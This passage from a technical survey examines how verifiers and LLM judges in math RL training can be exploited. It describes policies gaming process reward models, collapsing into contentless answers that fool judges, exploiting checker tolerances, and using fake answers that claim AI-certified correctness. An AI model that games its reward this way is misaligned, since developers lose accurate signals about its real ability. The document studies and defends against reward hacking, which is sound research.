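In the runs above, a language model checks a reward that comes mostly from rules. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reverses this. Its training verifier is a process reward model, a language model that scores each step of a solution, and its reference checker is Math-Verify, applied to the final answer.

For a response with $S$ steps and step scores $r_1,\dots,r_S$, each between 0 and 1, the reward is the product

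$$R = \prod_{j=1}^{S} r_j$$

This reward doesn't use the gold answer, so a response earns a high score if the process reward model rates every step as plausible, even if the final answer is wrong.

When Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way on the MATH dataset, the model scored 31.2% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school problems, compared with 71.1% when the final-answer check set the reward. On MATH-500 the scores were 14.2% and 39.8%. In a further run, the process reward model set the reward only when every response in a group failed the final-answer check, and the GSM8K score was 71.0%. The damage therefore came from letting the process reward model override the final-answer check in groups where that check separated right answers from wrong ones.

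The process score rose quickly while the final-answer reward stayed almost flat, as expected if the model was exploiting the process reward model. This is weak evidence of exploitation, though, because the final-answer reward was likely to stay flat either way. The researchers measured both on a subset of hard problems, chosen because the model had failed every attempt at them after one pass of ordinary GRPO training. The final-answer reward on these problems stayed near zero for every method, including ordinary GRPO.

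The methods differed more clearly when scored by a second process reward model, Math-Shepherd. The table compares VeriGate, the researchers' own method, with the run that optimised the process score directly. VeriGate uses relative step scores, and only in groups where every final answer fails.

| Grader | Process score as the reward | VeriGate |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model used in training | 0.508 | 0.201 |
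| Math-Shepherd, not used in training | 0.033 | 0.142 |
| Final-answer check | 0.017 | 0.016 |

The direct optimisation and VeriGate runs score practically the same on the final-answer check. The process reward model used in training scores direct optimisation far higher, but under Math-Shepherd it gets less than a quarter of VeriGate's score. This strongly suggests that the model had learned to produce what one particular grader rewards. Incorrect responses with high process scores were also longer and had more steps than those with low scores. Math-Shepherd is the weaker of the two graders, so its score for any single solution deserves some caution.

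Even so, the exploited reward sometimes worked better than the alternative. When Agrawal and colleagues trained only on the hard MATH problems, optimising the process score directly gave 64.5% on GSM8K, compared with 49.4% for ordinary GRPO. Ordinary GRPO rarely gets any signal from problems the model never solves, so the flawed reward was apparently more useful than almost no reward.

Model size may matter too. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on the full dataset scored nearly the same on GSM8K with the process reward (92.0%) as with the final-answer reward (92.3%). But the researchers trained only a small set of added weights in the larger model and all the weights in the smaller one, so the results don't show that larger models are less prone to this exploit.

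Gupta and Joshi describe another way to test a process reward model, by rephrasing the responses and scoring them again. In one study, 43% of the reward gained during GRPO training disappeared after rephrasing. Rephrasing should leave the mathematics intact, so this part of the gain must have come from the wording.

### Other runs, and how far the evidence reaches

Gupta and Joshi also report that some models trained with LLM judges collapsed into giving contentless answers. In one study, 94% of outputs were contentless, and in another, 5 of 10 random seeds collapsed on MATH. Since the same judge and policy can collapse or not depending on the seed, a single run without an exploit is fairly weak evidence that the judge is safe. This applies to Huang and colleagues' off-the-shelf judge and, to a lesser extent, to xVerify-3B, which offline results also support.

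The reward can also come from the model's own answers. Majority-vote training counts the most common answer in a group as correct, so a model can increase its reward by becoming more consistent, whether its answers are right or wrong. This reward doesn't use the stored gold answers, so researchers can use them as the reference checker. In one such run from the survey, the share of rewards that agreed with the gold answers fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising. In another, rollout accuracy fell from 44% to 2.4%.

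Models can also exploit rule-based checkers. The survey includes a set of logic puzzles in which the model should infer a general rule, but the checker tests only whether it labels the given examples correctly. Models learned to list the labels one by one instead, and the training reward began to diverge from a stricter reward at about step 250. Math-Verify's good record on DeepScaleR therefore depends partly on the task, because when a math problem has a short answer, what the checker tests is closer to what the developer wants.

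Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model, 44 use Qwen, and the trained models rarely exceed 32 billion parameters. Several of the central results come from a single seed. Huang and colleagues' runs took about three days each on 32 H100 GPUs, which helps explain why researchers seldom repeat them. The timing of a divergence is probably the least transferable result, because it depends on how soon the model happens to sample an answer that the grader wrongly accepts.

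## Strict rules and symbolic libraries as the reference checker

Regrading with GPT-4o requires running a language model on every sampled answer, and some of its grades will be wrong. String rules or a symbolic algebra library can grade an answer on a CPU, usually in a fraction of a second, and they give the same result every time apart from timeouts. These checkers are especially useful when part of the reward comes from a language model, because text that wrongly earns a high score from the model has no effect on them. Their main weakness is that they reject many correct answers.

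### How each checker decides that two answers match

Exact string match accepts an answer only if it matches the gold answer character for character. Normalised string match first rewrites both strings with a fixed list of rules, such as replacing the LaTeX command \dfrac with \frac. These rules can only remove differences that whoever wrote them anticipated.

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* converts both answers into SymPy expressions. According to its documentation, it starts with a string comparison and a structural comparison, which matches $a+b$ with $b+a$. For numeric expressions, it also compares the values to a set precision and checks whether their difference simplifies to zero.

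A SymPy cascade runs similar tests in order. The one in Xin's audit tries an exact string match, then a numeric comparison with a relative tolerance, then a symbolic comparison. The table shows how typical checkers of each kind would treat four responses.

| Gold answer | Response | Exact string | Normalised string | Math-Verify | SymPy cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, written with \frac | 1/2, written with \dfrac | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
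| $\sqrt{8}$ | $2\sqrt{2}$ | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| $(x-1)^2$ | $x^2-2x+1$ | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |

The second and third rows come from a blog post, *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), which lists both as correct answers that string matching missed. This is clearly right for $\sqrt{8}$, but for $(x-1)^2$ it depends on the question. If the problem was to factor $x^2-2x+1$, the response only copied the problem, and a symbolic checker would accept this trick on every factoring problem. Math-Verify blocks one version of the trick by rejecting the inequality $1<x<2$ when the gold answer is an interval such as (1, 2). Otherwise, a model asked to solve an inequality could just repeat it.

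The same post compares three ways of grading 4,000 Qwen3-8B responses to MATH-500 problems. A string match that looks for "Answer:" accepts 18.55% of them, the same string match with a fallback to boxed answers accepts 78.15%, and Math-Verify accepts 96.35%. About three quarters of the difference between the lowest and highest rates therefore comes from finding the answer, and the rest from comparing it. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* reports a similar effect on its public leaderboard, where the scores of DeepSeek models almost tripled after the switch to Math-Verify because the old grader couldn't extract boxed answers.

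### Settings that change Math-Verify's verdicts

Math-Verify has changed how it handles multiple boxed answers between versions. Hugging Face's *Releases*, its change log, describes a bug in which a response that boxed 1, retracted it and then boxed 2 was parsed as the pair 1, 2. Version 0.4.1 fixed this for boxes that aren't connected. The library tries the last match first, which should keep a model from gaining by boxing several guesses. But if SymPy can't represent that match, Math-Verify tries another, so it may not grade the final answer. Versions 0.7.0 and 0.8.0 changed the handling of multiple boxes again, and PyPI's *recent updates for math-verify* lists a version 0.9.0 from January 2026. A developer should use one version for the whole run and first test it on a few responses with several boxes.

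Math-Verify compares sets by their elements and can evaluate an expression first, so {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4} matches {1, 2, 3, 4}. The change log also lists comparisons between tuples and sets, and a non-strict mode that can match expressions with different variable names. Both are risky in a reference checker. For example, the point (1, 2) is not the same answer as the set {1, 2}.

The numeric tolerance is a number of decimal places. CAMEL-AI's *camel.verifiers.math verifier*, which documents a wrapper around Math-Verify, gives a default of six. At that setting, 0.333333 matches 1/3, and 10,001 doesn't match 10,000. But the check is weak for very small numbers. A probability of 0.0000003 rounds to zero, so the answer 0 would presumably pass.

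Timeouts and crashes are easy to overlook. Since version 0.6.2, Math-Verify has applied a single time limit to the whole parsing step. Version 0.8.0 added an option, raise_on_error, that passes internal errors on to the calling program. Without it, an answer that crashed the library can look like one it compared and rejected. *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* shows that CAMEL-AI's wrapper avoids part of this problem by reporting a parsing failure as an error. The wrapper's default time limit is 30 seconds, while *math rubric*, the documentation of another Math-Verify wrapper for RL, gives 5 seconds. A complicated expression could therefore pass in one setup and time out in the other.

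Hugging Face recommends turning off the repair of malformed LaTeX when computing rewards. With repair on, "frac13" is read as 1/3. A reference checker should probably turn it off too. The recommended settings leave unit handling on, which turns "10 cm" into 10, so an answer in the wrong unit would presumably pass.

### What these checkers catch and what they miss

Huang and colleagues tested language-model judges with fake answers, some of which opened with a claim to be an AI assistant that knows the answer is correct. Such a claim can lead a judge to accept a wrong answer, but a rule-based checker ignores it because it only extracts an answer and compares it with the reference. Rule-based checkers also reject the lone symbols and random strings that the fine-tuned judge accepted.

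Checkers that compare answers exactly reject near-misses. In Xin's audit, a string normaliser and both configurations of Math-Verify rejected every off-by-one answer, regardless of the size of the gold answer. If the training verifier has a loose tolerance, regrading with any of these three would expose a model that had learned to give answers that are close but wrong.

Strict rules and symbolic libraries can't catch an error in code that they share with the training verifier. If both graders use Math-Verify to find the answer, both will accept a response that mentions the gold value in prose without marking a final answer, as in Ray's ten constructed examples. Even two separately written graders may call the same library to read LaTeX. A developer can reduce this risk by writing a separate extractor for the reference checker, such as one that requires exactly one boxed answer and takes its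 raw text.

Comparing the two graders also misses wrong gold answers. If the stored answer is 36 and the true answer is 35, both graders accept 36 and reject 35. A model that sees the problem several times could learn to answer 36, and the disputed share would stay at zero. To find this error, a person or another model has to solve the problem without looking at the gold answer.

### Precision and recall on ordinary outputs

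Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. Huang and colleagues measured both for three rule-based graders on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth. Precision was above 99%, except for Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1, where it was 98.8%. Recall was lower:

| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
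|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (string matching) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-Math (parses LaTeX) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Math-Verify (parses LaTeX) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The paper says that rule-based graders have an average recall of 86%, falling to 78% on Skywork-OR1. Both figures match only the string-based grader. The two graders that parse LaTeX reject about half as many correct answers as the string-based grader does.

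Graders that parse LaTeX also have lower recall on stronger models. Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on two reasoning models and was higher on weaker ones. Huang and colleagues argue that this happens because only strong models solve the problems with complicated answers, which are the hardest to match. For example, a rule-based grader rejected $\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{24}$ when the gold answer was $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose 4 items from $n$. A model that improves during RL could therefore cause more false rejections without learning any exploit.

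Even a reference checker with high precision can reject many correct answers, and each one that the training verifier accepted becomes a disputed acceptance. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 problems correctly, and the training verifier accepts all of these plus 20 wrong answers. A reference checker with a recall of 0.93 rejects 42 of the correct answers. Even if it also rejects all 20 wrong ones, two thirds of the 62 disputed acceptances are correct. With a recall of 0.78, there are 152 disputed acceptances, and 87% of them are correct. Someone has to read a sample of them to tell the correct answers from the wrong ones.

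Because a model's outputs change during RL, precision is better tested by reading outputs from models that have already trained against the checker. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa et al., 2026) did this for models trained to disprove false theorems. A short Python program for each theorem tested the proposed counterexample and determined the reward. One of the researchers then judged 177 outputs from several trained models. The programs had accepted 101 of these, of which 99 were valid, and rejected 76, of which 74 were invalid. The audit found no reward hacking, but with a sample this small, the true rate of wrong acceptances could be from about 0.5% to 7%.

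### An audit with rewritten gold answers

Measuring recall on model outputs requires someone to decide which outputs are correct. Xin's audit, a preprint from September 2026, avoids this by rewriting gold answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a space or writing a fraction as a decimal. Any rejection of such a rewrite is a false negative by construction. Rewrites that change the meaning, such as adding 1, test for false positives in the same way.

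The audit used 43 kinds of rewrite on 4,990 gold answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Of the gold answers, 2,000 were synthetic, because sets and intervals are rare in the source datasets. Xin scored each checker only on the forms it claims to handle. These are the results for rewrites that preserve meaning:

| Checker | Accepted | Returned any verdict | Accepted, out of those judged |
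|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| SymPy cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The string normaliser did better than the symbolic library because about half of the rewrites in the Math-Verify LaTeX test changed only whitespace or punctuation, for example by adding a full stop or a new line. The normaliser rejected 4.4% of these rewrites, and Math-Verify with LaTeX extraction rejected 37.2%. Those rejections account for 93% of that Math-Verify configuration's failures. Xin's counts imply that Math-Verify accepted about 97% of the other rewrites and the normaliser about 95%. The ranking therefore depends on how often a model writes stray spaces and full stops, and Xin notes that real outputs don't contain the different rewrites equally often. Stripping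 these characters before calling Math-Verify would take one line of code.

Xin writes that the order of the checkers stays the same without the synthetic answers, but the top two swap places, with the cascade at 88.3% and the normaliser at 87.8%.

The 49.9% disagreement between Xin's two configurations of Math-Verify probably exaggerates how unpredictable the library is in normal use. Xin calls LaTeX extraction the default, but according to Hugging Face's documentation, the default combines LaTeX and plain-expression extraction. If each of Xin's configurations used only one of the two, the combined default could accept many rewrites that one of them missed. The disagreement does show that naming Math-Verify is not enough to describe a reference checker. A useful description also gives the version and the extraction settings.

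### When a checker returns no verdict

The SymPy cascade's coverage, the fraction of outputs on which it returns a verdict, was 87.3%. It never rejected a correct rewrite that it judged, and all of its failures came from the other 12.7%. It returned no verdict for any set or unreduced fraction, and unreduced fractions made up 52% of its failures.

Low coverage can distort the disputed share. Suppose the training verifier accepts 600 answers and the cascade returns no verdict on 12.7% of them, or about 76. If the regrading software counts these as rejections, the disputed share rises by almost 13 points for reasons unrelated to the model. If the software drops them, the disputed share describes only the other 524 answers, and an exploit that involves set notation would never appear in it. Reporting missing verdicts as a third category, broken down by answer form, is safer.

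A coverage of 100% can also be misleading. Unless Xin turned on the raise_on_error option, some of Math-Verify's rejections may have been internal errors that the library reported as "not equal". Cobi's *math grader* may also hide failures. Before calling SymPy, it checks the expression for too many unknown variables and for patterns known to make SymPy hang. This prevents timeouts, but if the grader treats an unevaluated expression as a mismatch, it can reject a correct answer without any symbolic comparison.

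### Why 10,001 passes for 10,000

The cascade is the grader, described earlier, that accepts off-by-one answers once the gold answer reaches 10,000. For a gold answer $g$ and a relative tolerance $\tau$, its numeric test accepts a response $x$ if

$$|x-g| \le \tau\,|g|$$

With $\tau = 10^{-4}$, the permitted error is 1 for a gold answer of 10,000 and 0.9 for 9,000, so 10,001 passes but 9,001 fails. Above 10,000, the number of wrong integers that pass grows with the gold answer, reaching ten at 50,000 and 200 at a million.

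The cascade accepted 16% of Xin's off-by-one answers, averaged over gold answers of all sizes. Its errors are completely predictable, although the average makes them look random.

A model would probably struggle to turn the off-by-one error into a general exploit. It can't choose the gold answer, so the error only earns reward on problems with large answers. In Xin's second study, large numbers were the main answer form in 243 of 24,998 groups, or about 1%. The model's answer also has to be wrong by less than 0.01%, and an attempt that gets this close has usually solved nearly all of the problem correctly. The most likely harm is that training fails to correct mistakes the model already makes, such as counting one item too many.

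Rounding is easier to exploit. A number of any size rounded to five significant figures is within 0.005% of its true value, so 1.4142 passes for $\sqrt{2}$. A model could learn to give numerical estimates when problems ask for exact values, and Egashira and colleagues' instruction-tuned model did plateau at this tolerance.

As a reference checker, the cascade would still catch some tolerance exploits. If the training verifier accepts errors of up to 1%, the cascade catches those between 0.01% and 1% but misses smaller ones. Cobi's grader avoids the off-by-one problem by requiring integers to match exactly. It also requires reduced fractions, so it would reject 2/4 when the gold answer is 1/2.

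Measuring precision on ordinary outputs would barely reveal this flaw. Public copies of the Qwen-Math grading code contain the same relative tolerance, yet in Huang and colleagues' tests that grader's precision rounded to 1.00 on all four datasets. Suppose a checker accepts 7,000 of 10,000 ordinary responses, and 100 of the responses have gold answers above the threshold. Even if five of those 100 are off by one, precision falls by only 0.07 percentage points. Running the checker on responses that equal the gold answer plus 1 exposes the flaw within a few minutes.

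### The best checker depends on the answer form

Xin's second study compared rule-based checkers with human labels on 5,556 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often three of the checkers agreed with the human labels. The numeric checker uses the $10^{-4}$ tolerance and can also read fractions, percentages and sets.

| Answer form | Exact string | Normalised string | Numeric |
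|---|---|---|---|
| Small numbers | 76.3% | 77.0% | 99.2% |
| Large numbers | 86.9% | 91.2% | 97.6% |
| Fractions | 72.0% | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Square roots | 89.0% | 96.8% | 91.7% |
| Intervals and tuples | 63.5% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| Answers with a final full stop | 83.8% | 83.8% | 75.0% |

The numeric checker is the most accurate of the three on numbers and fractions, and normalised string match is the most accurate on roots and intervals. On large numbers, the numeric checker beats exact string match by almost 11 points despite its off-by-one flaw, presumably because correct answers in an unexpected format are far more common in ordinary responses than answers that are wrong by one.

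The columns aren't fully comparable, because the numeric checker returned a verdict on only 36.4% of the labelled responses, while the two string checkers graded all of them. The responses the numeric checker could grade were probably the easier ones.

Xin then built a combined checker that uses the most accurate option for each answer form, with a small language-model judge among the options. It agreed with the human labels 97.1% of the time, at a coverage of 55.6%. That accuracy is likely an overestimate, because Xin used the same labels to choose the options and to measure the result. Only 136 labelled answers end in a full stop, for instance, so the option that scored best on them could easily have done so by chance. A developer copying this design should choose the checkers on one part of the labels and measure accuracy on the rest.

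Two annotators both labelled 200 of the responses and agreed on every one. Xin points out that perfect agreement is unusual for a task with ambiguous cases and recommends repeating the study with a blinded protocol. The 200 responses may have been easy, in which case the agreement is little evidence that the labels on harder ones are reliable.

The accuracy figures also make the checkers look more different than they are on typical outputs, because Xin selected responses for labelling partly by whether the checkers disagreed about them. Across all 199,984 responses, exact string match accepted 24.7% and the numeric checker accepted 26.3%. When Xin recomputed the GRPO advantages, switching between these two checkers reversed the sign of at least one advantage in only 0.83% of groups. But a difference of 1.6 points is large for a measure of disagreement. If the numeric checker were the training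 verifier and exact string match the reference checker, the reference checker would reject at least 6% of accepted responses before the model had learned any exploit.

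## LLM judges as the reference checker

A language model judge accepts many correct answers that rule-based checkers reject, so fewer disagreements between the graders have to be checked by hand. But the model being trained can write text that leads the judge to accept a response with no answer in it. This matters most if the training verifier accepts the same text, because both graders then mark the response correct and regrading doesn't reveal the exploit.

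### What the judge sees

A judge needs the gold answer and something to compare it with. The other inputs are a design choice:

| Shown with the gold answer | What the judge can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted answer | Wrong values, including near-misses | Answers that don't suit the question; anything outside the extracted text |
| Extracted answer and problem | Also answers that don't suit the question | Anything outside the extracted text |
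| Whole response and problem | Also competing answers, hedging and unreadable text | Errors in responses whose wording misleads the judge |

A judge that sees only the reference answer and the model's answer can work out that 45° equals $\pi/4$, which a rule-based grader missed in an example from Huang and colleagues. But it needs to see the problem to reject a response that just repeats the expression to be factored, which symbolic checkers also accept.

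If the judge sees only an extracted answer, its grade depends on the extractor. Suppose the gold answer is 1/2, a response boxes 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, and the training verifier's extractor picks whichever box matches. A judge that receives "1/2" from that extractor will mark the response correct. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o only extracted answers when regrading, so it could catch errors in comparing answers but probably not errors in extracting them.

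A judge that reads the whole response can see all three boxes. It can also reject an answer that hedges, especially if prompted to. But it uses more compute, the extra text could sway its verdict, and it may start grading the reasoning when the developer wanted a verdict on the final answer.

Changing the grading instructions can reverse a judge's verdict. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, judges given a list of criteria preferred the model's responses after RL, while judges without the list preferred its responses from before RL. Gupta and Joshi report that judges without the list preferred the earlier responses on 78.4% of prompts. A math judge that only compares final answers would likewise miss it if the explanations got worse.

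### Agreement with people on ordinary answers

The main case for trusting GPT-4o is that it agrees with people. Huang and colleagues took 200 answers from each of five datasets, four of them mathematical, and had two annotators grade all 1,000 under the instructions GPT-4o received. The average agreement was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, with an F1 score of 0.98. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

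$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts that match and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance. If three quarters of the answers were correct, $p_e$ would be about 0.63, and a kappa of 0.93 would mean that GPT-4o and the annotators agreed on about 97% of answers. Kappa was lowest, at 0.91, on Skywork-OR1 and on the dataset that wasn't purely mathematical.

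This is good evidence about ordinary answers, but like the offline tests of the fine-tuned judge, the sample probably contained almost none of the meaningless answers from the collapsed run. If two of the 1,000 had been meaningless and GPT-4o had accepted both, agreement would have fallen by only 0.2 points.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the same LLM judges on ordinary responses and on responses that contain no answer, so every acceptance of the second kind was a false positive. They wrote ten very short no-answer responses and paired each one with every problem in five test sets, three of them mathematical, which gave about 180,000 verdicts per judge. GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of these on average, even though its kappa with human graders on 500 ordinary responses was 0.90.

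The table adds accuracy on VerifyBench and its harder version, two public benchmarks with human labels for testing judges.

| Judge | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | Contentless responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 85.3% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 84.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 94.3% | 78.3% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 92.5% | 77.1% | 80.6% |

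The judges score within about 3 points of each other on VerifyBench, but the rates at which they accept contentless responses differ by almost 75 points. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is as accurate as GPT-4o on ordinary responses but more than four times as likely to accept a contentless one. The harder benchmark ranks the judges in the same order as the last column, but it would be hard to predict such large differences in acceptance from its scores.

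Zhao and colleagues discovered this weakness when a policy trained with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge collapsed into responses of fewer than 30 tokens. In this run, mentioned earlier, 94% of outputs became contentless. The judge's VerifyBench score is above 92%, the level at which judges improved the model they trained in another study from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better on either test. A developer who wants to use a newer judge should run both tests, since accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor predictor of accuracy on contentless ones.

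### Susceptibility by type of judge

Huang and colleagues tested 16 open models as judges. They paired each of 471 DeepScaleR problems with 13 kinds of fake answer, some empty or meaningless and others asserting that the answer was correct. The table groups the judges by type and gives the range within each group.

| Type of judge | Average accepted | Accepted for the worst kind of fake answer |
|---|---|---|
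| Math-specialised generative, 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | 12–24% | 38–78% |
| General generative, up to 14 billion | 2–12% | 5–43% |
| General generative, 32 to 72 billion | 1–3% | 7–17% |
| Generative, fine-tuned for grading | 8–19% | 29–35% |
| xVerify (discriminative) | 0.1–0.4% | 0.4–1.1% |

Math-specialised models were the easiest to mislead, although they seem the natural choice for grading math. Even the 72-billion-parameter math model accepted 12% of fake answers, ten times as many as the general model of the same size.

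When a judge sets the reward, the last column matters more than the average, because a policy can exploit the judge with just one kind of fake answer. One 32-billion-parameter general model accepted 2.6% of fake answers on average but 16.6% of one kind. A reference checker doesn't set the reward, so training doesn't directly push the policy toward the fake answers that the checker accepts most often.

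One published example from the collapsed run suggests how a judge goes wrong. The gold answer was 0.3 and the response contained no number. In its written reasoning, the fine-tuned judge described the response as a set containing 0.3 and then declared the two answers equivalent. It had apparently taken the 0.3 from the gold answer in its prompt. Rule-based graders keep the gold answer and the response separate, so they can't make this mistake.

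A judge can also be too strict. The off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model accepted only 72% to 78% of correct answers when it graded alone, while Math-Verify accepted 88% to 95%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model overthinking easy cases. Used as a reference checker, it would produce more false disputes than the rules it replaced.

### How much the prompt explains

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 1.2% of fake answers in Huang and colleagues' test and 66.8% in Zhao and colleagues'. The two sets of responses differ, but the prompt is probably the main reason. Huang and colleagues left the problem out of the prompt for off-the-shelf judges, while Zhao and colleagues included it. When Zhao and colleagues removed the problem as well, acceptance fell sharply:

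| Judge | Test set | With the problem | Without the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | 22.1% | 6.1% |

A plausible explanation is that a capable judge solves the problem itself, sees that its solution matches the gold answer, and overlooks the response. GPT-4o's results fit this, since it accepted 21.5% of contentless responses on grade-school problems and only 3.6% on competition problems, which it could solve less often. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern, accepting 4.7% on grade-school problems and 28.2% on competition problems, so this can't be the whole explanation.

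Seeing the problem may also partly explain why Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was easier to mislead than the model it came from.

Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the problem out when grading mathematics. But without the problem, a judge used as the reference checker could no longer catch outputs that just copy the expression they were supposed to factor. Grading each output both with and without the problem would avoid this trade-off. Outputs on which the two verdicts differ are good candidates for a person to read.

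The problem can't explain why GPT-4o looked so much better in the regrading, because both prompts included it. They differ in other ways:

| | GPT-4o in Huang and colleagues' regrading | GPT-4o in Zhao and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Text to grade | Extracted answer | Whole response |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Yes | No |
| Instruction to reject unclear responses | No | Yes |

Having a judge reason before its verdict does not reliably prevent it from accepting contentless responses. Zhao and colleagues had two Qwen judges reason first and take a majority vote over five attempts. The larger judge's average acceptance rate for contentless responses across the test sets fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the smaller one's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. They did not test reasoning and voting separately, or try the combination on GPT-4o. Instructing a judge to reject unclear responses isn't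 enough either, since GPT-4o had such an instruction in the test where it accepted 14.6%.

Answer extraction is the most likely protection against contentless responses, because most of them have no marked final answer to send to the judge. This works only if the software rejects a response when the extractor finds nothing, instead of asking the judge to grade an empty field. Extraction doesn't help if the policy puts nonsense where the answer belongs, as happened in the collapsed run.

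GPT-4o's regraded reward fell steeply in that run, so it must have rejected most of the nonsense, though not necessarily all of it. In Zhao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o accepted 17.5% of contentless responses to MATH problems. If a policy wrote only such responses and the training verifier accepted them all, that rate would still leave a gap of more than 80 points between the two rewards. GPT-4o can therefore be reliable enough to expose an exploit of another judge and still be unsafe as the training verifier.

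This calculation assumes that the policy's choice of nonsense is unrelated to GPT-4o's weaknesses. GPT-4o's acceptance rate on MATH ranged from 0.8% to 42.6% across the ten contentless responses. A policy trained against a similar judge would tend to settle on responses near the top of that range, which would make the gap smaller.

### Is it the direct verdict that makes xVerify robust?

Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative judges. They suggest that xVerify is hard to mislead because it writes no reasoning that a response could influence, and because training it to classify answers as right or wrong may have taught it to ignore irrelevant text.

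Zhao and colleagues' results support the second reason. In their main test, the general-purpose models answered only YES or NO, yet two of them accepted 67% and 81% of contentless responses. Asking for a direct verdict therefore doesn't by itself prevent a judge from accepting such responses.

Training on direct verdicts seems to help a lot. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted 12.6% of contentless responses, while a version that another group had fine-tuned on 160,000 graded responses accepted 1.1%. Zhao and colleagues then added 20,000 negative examples, each containing only the opening sentence of a solution. The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted 0.1% on average and at most 2.9% in any single test. Its training data contained none of the ten test responses. Its accuracy on VerifyBench was 94.5%, slightly above GPT-4o's.

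Fine-tuning gave less protection to judges that reason first. General-verifier, which writes out its reasoning, accepted 9.7% in the same test and 87% in the worst case. Fine-tuned judges that give a verdict directly therefore look safest, although the judges also differ in size, prompt and training data.

A judge that rejects known fake answers may still accept new ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that fine-tuned a judge on inputs it had wrongly accepted. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search for weaknesses found inputs that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM only offline, so it is unclear how well it would hold up against a policy that trains on its verdicts.

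A direct verdict also gives the developer no explanation to check. The developer can sensibly use a discriminative judge to count disputed acceptances and a generative one to explain a small sample of them. The developer should also read the responses, since the explanation may be as confused as the one about 0.3.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

If the training judge and the reference judge come from the same model family, shared training data could give them the same weaknesses. So developers often choose a reference judge from another company, or a panel of several judges.

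In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, an Apple preprint, Kohli (2026) measured how independent the errors of different LLM judges are. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39.

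The design effect, used earlier for rollouts of the same problem, converts this correlation into a number of independent votes. For nine judges it is $1 + 8 \times 0.39 \approx 4.1$, so the panel is equivalent to $9/4.1 \approx 2.2$ independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason first increased the correlation between their errors. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped.

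Choosing a judge from a different family made surprisingly little difference. The correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Family mattered somewhat more in a second task, where judges chose the better of two responses and the difference was about 0.11.

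Judging sentence pairs is a poor substitute for comparing math answers, because people often disagree about the right label. When a label is debatable, all the judges may reject it for the same good reason, and the method counts this as a shared error. But ambiguity doesn't seem to explain most of the result. The panel was still worth only 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on the second task, which has fixed correct answers. The correlation between judges could still be quite different on math answers, and their correlation on exploit outputs is a separate quantity.

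To see what such a correlation would do to regrading, suppose two judges each accept 15% of an exploit's outputs. If their errors are independent, both accept 2.3%. With a correlation of 0.39, both accept

$$0.15^2 + 0.39 \times 0.15 \times 0.85 \approx 7.2\%$$

The second judge still helps, but about three times as many bad outputs pass both.

A panel's voting rule can obscure a weakness that one judge shares with the training verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a criterion as wrongly credited only if all three judges rejected it. One of those judges, GPT-5.4, comes from the same company as the weak training verifier, GPT-4o-mini. If the two share a weakness, the count would miss the resulting errors even when the other two judges caught them. Reporting each judge's rejections separately would reveal these cases.

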